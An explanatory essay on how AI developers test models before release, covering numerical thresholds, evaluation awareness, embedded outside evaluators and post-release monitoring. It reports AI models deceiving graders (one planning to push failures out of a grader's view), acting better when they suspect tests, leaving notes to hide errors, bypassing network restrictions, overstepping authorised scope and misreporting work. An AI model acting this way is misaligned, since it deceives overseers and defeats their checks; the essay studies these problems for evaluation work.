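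People can disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been crossed. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The blogger thezvi disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.88, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28. The best estimate is below 2 but the range includes it, so the result depends on whether Anthropic can rely on the best estimate or must rule out a doubling. METR's estimate also concerned a different internal model, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

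The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. The rule applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration, so its answer depended on more than tests of the model it was releasing.

To assess behaviour, developers rely heavily on comparing a new model with an earlier one. This suits the audit scores, which mean little on their own, and it catches a model that has become clearly worse. But it can't show that the earlier model was good enough, and it can let standards slip. For example, a developer might accept any increase of up to 10 per cent in the rate of some fault, because a change that small could be noise. If the rate rises by the full 10 per cent with every release, it nearly doubles after seven releases. Anthropic released at least four new models or upgrades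 between late July and early November 2026, so this could happen within a year. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older model as well as the latest one would reveal the gradual increase.

Written arguments can drift in the same way. Anthropic explains how each new model changes its previous assessment of the risk from misaligned behaviour. thezvi likes this format but worries that it encourages the company to repeat an old argument and dismiss each small change that weakens it.

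Most releases also involve an overall judgement, because a new model is usually better in some respects and worse in others. Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model Anthropic had tested. But according to its system card, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in separate tests of computer tasks, which were run without the production safeguards. There is no published formula for weighing one result against the other. Anthropic released the model with external safeguards that block some harmful uses.

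A judgement can also take account of evidence from outside the release tests. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in Opus 5 as very low. By 1 September, it had raised its rating to low because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, a change Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty. It released Claude Fable 5.1 that day despite the higher rating.

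When developers rely on overall judgement, outsiders can't tell what result would have changed the decision. thezvi calls Anthropic's risk assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions, and he wants the company to specify what higher scores would have crossed a threshold. Setting the threshold before the tests would make a bad result harder to explain away. But a rule fixed in advance can't cover unforeseen kinds of fault, and developers may start training models to only just meet it.

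### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned release because of internal assessments. GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to complete complex tasks with less human help, was due to launch in October in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding product, Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September.

The firmest evidence about why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who spoke on the record. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard. Free Press Journal's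 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that Jain told the newspaper the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't identify.

These outlets also relay details from the Wall Street Journal's report that are not in Jain's quoted remarks. The model was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its actions, continued with tasks without asking permission, and tried to use external tools when this was unsafe. Rai writes that OpenAI itself described the model as "deceptive", but Jain's quoted remarks are milder. A false report of completed work might be a deliberate lie, a careless mistake or a habit that training rewarded, and it is unclear from the published accounts which of these occurred.

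Jain said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off. A model that gives up easily is frustrating, but it rarely goes far beyond its instructions. Training it to persist makes it more useful but may also make it more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between these aims.

The decision fits the promise that OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In 2025, it had put users' approval ahead of its experts' doubts about behaviour, but in 2026 it held back a more persistent model because of its behaviour, a day before its annual developer conference. One case doesn't establish that OpenAI now follows a consistent rule, though. The company had just paused some work on its most capable models after another model got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and it was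 under scrutiny for earlier incidents. The same test results might not have stopped a release when the company was under less pressure.

The rule is also unclear. Jain's reference to a bar suggests a fixed standard, while the results on the two unnamed evaluations suggest a comparison with the previous model. Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the model would have to improve before the company released it.

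### What other developers publish

Developers usually publish system cards when they release a model, so outsiders learn much more about candidates that pass than about those that fail. The amount of detail also varies between releases. In 2025, OpenAI said it described its safety testing in system cards for big launches. Smaller updates got release notes, and OpenAI admitted that the notes for the GPT-4o update had said too little about the changes.

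In late 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 ran to 150 pages, while Google gave a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts the two and complains that Google often mentioned a test without giving the result, and that Anthropic sometimes did the same. A longer card gives readers more opportunity to find a weak argument, though it doesn't mean the model is safer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contained enough detail for thezvi to conclude in *GPT 5.5* that the model probably posed no major new risks and behaved much like its predecessors.

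Readers can't compare companies from their cards, because each company chooses its own scenarios, judges and definitions of failure. Running the same test on every company's models avoids this problem. In 2025, Anthropic used its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own. Anthropic found no severe misalignment in either company's models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3. However, Anthropic designed the test itself and ran it on models that were already in public use, so the results came too late to inform the decision to release them.

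## Does good behaviour in testing show how a model will behave in use?

A developer that releases a model because it did well in tests is predicting that the model will behave about as well for users. This prediction can be wrong even if the tests are large and careful. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and its training and tests may have the same gaps. The company that built the model also usually runs the tests, interprets the results and chooses what to publish.

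### When a model recognises a test

Suppose testers give an assistant the houseplant plan, which is unusually tidy except for one large error two pages after the price. An assistant that has seen many tests may suspect a trap, check the figures and find the loss. The same assistant may praise a real customer's messier plan without checking it. Training may have made it more careful with text that resembles a test, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

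Suppose the assistant recognises 80 per cent of test scenarios, and flatters the user in 0.1 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others:

measured rate = 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

If the model never treats real requests as tests, and those requests are otherwise similar to the test scenarios, it will flatter 2 per cent of users, about four times the measured rate. If a later version recognises 95 per cent of the scenarios as tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.2 per cent, although users are no better off.

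The simplest way to measure this evaluation awareness is to count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method on an early version of the model. In a test of whether it would start sabotaging safety research, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for Opus 4.7.

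Testers can also ask a model whether it thinks a transcript comes from a test. At the end of finished transcripts, Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 how likely each was to be a synthetic evaluation, and compared the answers with those for 89 real coding sessions by its staff. The model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones, which Anthropic calls concerning because it had put far more work into making the simulations realistic than most alignment tests receive. Opus 4.8 had more trouble with tests that continued real sessions and used real tools, though almost all the text in these transcripts came from the original sessions. AISI found that Opus 4.8 could tell real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy, up from 68 per cent for Opus 4.7.

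The question itself may prompt the model to look for clues it would otherwise ignore. A model could also hide its ability by answering badly on purpose.

A third method is to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads. Researchers record the activations for a sentence saying that the assistant is being tested, and for a matching sentence saying that it is having a conversation. They subtract the second set from the first to get a pattern associated with being tested, and can then measure how strongly that pattern appears in any transcript.

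Anthropic used three such patterns, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. About 30 per cent of the simulated coding sessions modelled on real ones scored no higher than the median real session. If the measure couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the figure would be about 50 per cent. Tests unrelated to coding stood out much more. This method can detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words, but the patterns may also respond to something else, such as the slightly artificial style of model-written text.

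### Suppressing the signs of awareness

Researchers can also subtract a pattern from the activations while the model is working, to see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with an earlier version of Opus 4.8 on 200 audit scenarios, a set in which the model mentioned being tested somewhat more often than usual. Suppressing any of the three patterns made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. It more often cooperated with misuse, deceived users and left out important facts. Self-preservation and other behaviours that had been almost absent remained rare. In the scenarios that changed most, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning and then ignored it in its answer.

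Some of this effect may have come from suppression damaging the model. As a control, the researchers suppressed irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving at a station and leaving it. This also reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour, generally by less than suppressing the relevant patterns did, although suppressing one irrelevant pattern reduced the mentions about as much. Suppression also made the model's output worse.

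Suppose a model's average misbehaviour score is 1.5, and it rises to 1.7 when researchers suppress an irrelevant pattern and to 2.0 when they suppress one linked to testing. At most, the 0.3-point difference between the two increases is evidence that the model's awareness of tests affects its behaviour, and even that could be an overestimate if suppressing the second pattern is more disruptive.

Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness may make Opus 4.8 modestly more honest and thorough. If so, its ordinary test results are somewhat better than its behaviour in use. The experiment can't measure the difference, because the scenarios were still artificial and nobody uses the altered model. A finding of no change would also have been inconclusive, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

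Models other than Claude have this problem too. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Apollo reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Apollo has also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

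Developers mainly respond by making tests more realistic, as Anthropic does when its audits continue real work sessions. This works well for office coding, where developers have plenty of real sessions to copy. It is much harder for rare, high-stakes situations, which Anthropic most needs to simulate because it has little real data like them.

### When training and tests overlap

A held-out test uses material that the developer kept out of training. If an assistant has trained on the houseplant plan, a good answer to it in a test may be little more than memory. A money-losing plan for a candle business would at least require the assistant to apply what it has learned to something new.

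Even a held-out test can go out of date, and a high score on it can then be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve. Anthropic's earlier browser test measured whether hidden instructions in web pages could hijack a model, and almost none succeeded against Opus 4.8. The company then had professional attackers look for new methods in 129 web environments that were more complex and were kept out of training. Anthropic found that when the model reasoned before acting but had no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in 62.8 per cent of these environments. The safeguards reduced this to 3.9 per cent. The attackers had developed their methods against Opus 4.7, so attacks designed for Opus 4.8 might have done better.

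New prompts also don't help when training and testing apply the same flawed standard. Suppose a developer treats sycophancy as excessive praise. Training removes the praise, and the assistant passes the test on the candle plan with a sober response that never mentions the loss. A test with a separately written standard, such as whether an accountant would endorse the advice, could reveal the fault.

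Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.8 follows Claude's constitution. An investigator model created scenarios from 40 areas of the document, and Opus 4.7 scored about 1,000 of the resulting conversations on 15 qualities, from −3 to +3. Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on all 15. But the constitution also shapes training, and Anthropic describes each part of the grading standard as concrete enough to train on directly. The result is therefore evidence only that training moved the model towards the document, at least as Opus 4.7 interprets it.

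### A critique of the Opus 4.8 assessment

A critique from June 2026 brings several of these doubts together. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, only that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. Its argument has three main premises:

1. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses reasoning that it never writes down.
2. Opus 4.8 can recognise tests, and may behave better when it does.
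3. The models that tested and judged Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so they may have agreed because they shared assumptions.

Anthropic's own results support the premise about unwritten reasoning. In roughly 0.1 per cent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's instructions. Researchers also used an experimental tool to turn Opus 4.8's internal activity into short descriptions, at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of sampled episodes. A Claude model then searched the descriptions for signs of reasoning about a grader. In about 5 per cent of episodes, it found signs of such reasoning that did not appear in the prompt or in Opus 4.8's writing. In 0.5 per cent, Opus 4.8 seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

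The two methods define exploitation differently, and the 0.5 per cent includes episodes in which the prompt itself mentioned grading. Anthropic also doesn't trust the new method to give precise rates. The results therefore don't show that exploitation is five times as common as the written reasoning suggests. Some reasoning probably goes unwritten, but the amount is unknown.

Anthropic replies that the model's growing interest in graders didn't lead to worse behaviour in its tests. However, when Claude Mythos Preview reviewed a draft of the assessment, it pointed out that there was no test specifically for training-gaming, meaning behaviour adapted to score well in training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

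The critique bases its premise about recognising tests on the suppression experiment, and acknowledges the problem with the controls. It argues that Anthropic has difficulty either way, because if the effect is real, some of the model's good behaviour depends on being tested, and if the effect is an artefact, the experiment can't offer much reassurance. This is mostly fair, but a model that behaved well only because it recognised tests would probably have changed more than moderately, so the result is evidence against the most alarming possibility.

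Most of the internal evidence does rely on related judges. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and scored the constitution test. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards each conducted half of the roughly 2,600 audit sessions. Each scored its own half, or possibly all of the sessions, since Anthropic describes the arrangement in slightly different ways. The two investigators' results generally agreed, which could be because both were accurate or because both had the same blind spot.

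Anthropic accepts that a model may score well because it reasons like its grader, but doesn't think this explains much of Opus 4.8's success. It cites a separate test of whether Claude favours itself. According to the critique, that test examines whether a judge gives higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. If so, it would detect favouritism but not mistakes that the judge and the tested model share.

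The critique gives less weight to one check that did use judges from different companies. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and AISI ran an open-source audit called Petri on models from several developers. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored every transcript. By their average scores, Opus 4.8 was the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly all six measures, so its good results don't depend entirely on Claude judges. The check was narrower, though, with only simulated tools and 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit. Averaging the scores can also hide disagreement among the judges.

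### What outside testers can examine

Outside testers can choose their own scenarios, but they need the developer's permission. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments covering deception, attempts to undermine oversight, long independent tasks, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

METR had remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what it published. In an earlier case, METR (2025) removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

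Other reviews concentrate on a company's evidence and reasoning. When METR assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but reviewers may still miss a problem that the company hasn't noticed.

A test's timing also limits what it can reveal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model before release couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can also do harm inside a company before release, and the danger during that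 period depends partly on the company's controls.

Observing a model during training can reveal behaviour that a short test of the finished model might miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports an OpenAI finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.

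Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive such access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table gives the terms for four of the arrangements, based on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's account.

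| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
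| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access to agreed models, periods and employees | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests and transcripts | Editorial control, subject to redactions, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

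METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but argues that the company appears to be retreating from a much stronger commitment.

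Much of the dispute is about assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. It said it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

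Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but not whether the missing evidence was serious.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees in October. It said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, but two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, as saying former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if staff think talking to them is risky.

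The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is another important gap, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public couldn't check whether it did.

### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators need funding, and the companies they assess can easily provide it. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on fees from developers.

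Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic will pay it directly to evaluate models, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. An evaluator with such ties could do honest work, but a harsh report might cost its parent company business worth far more than the evaluation fee.

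Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the developer still chooses whom to admit. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027, which gives it some reason to keep the relationship friendly. It has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge whether the limits mattered.

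### Checking the prediction against real use

Monitoring can show what a model does outside the tests. During internal use of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found attempts to bypass a network restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. (A completion is one piece of output from the model.) Its later system card for Opus 5 gives the same upper limit for attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions. These figures count only the attempts that the monitor caught. If there are no false alarms, then

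detected rate = true rate × share of attempts detected

| Share of attempts detected | Upper limit on the true rate | Attempts in 10 million completions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.2% | 20,000 |

A developer can't count the attempts that its monitor missed, but it can plant known examples or invite outsiders to try to evade the monitor. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that such an exercise found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on Opus 4.6.

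The attempts a monitor misses may also be the more serious ones. In one case, a model grader repeatedly told Opus 4.8 to continue because its tests were failing. The grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, so Opus 4.8 planned to stop writing "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic's monitoring caught this, probably partly because the model had written down its plan.

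The rate is higher when counted by task. If a long task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of containing an attempt, about 2 per cent of tasks will contain at least one. Attempts probably cluster in certain tasks, such as those where a restriction blocks the obvious solution, so the overall share would be below 2 per cent but much higher among those tasks.

Anthropic's staff also use models differently from the public. The internal traffic monitored for Opus 4.8 included evaluations as well as ordinary work, so it wasn't purely a record of real use.

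After release, a developer can compare its predictions with how the model behaves in use. Suppose its tests suggest that a model will flatter 0.5 per cent of people who ask about a business plan. A random sample of 2,000 such conversations should contain about ten cases. If reviewers found 40, the developer would know that its tests had missed something and could add similar cases to the next round. The comparison is most useful if the developer writes down the prediction before release and its reviewers apply the same definition of flattery in testing and in use.

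Even then, reviewers who see only the conversation may miss bad advice that the user was happy to receive.
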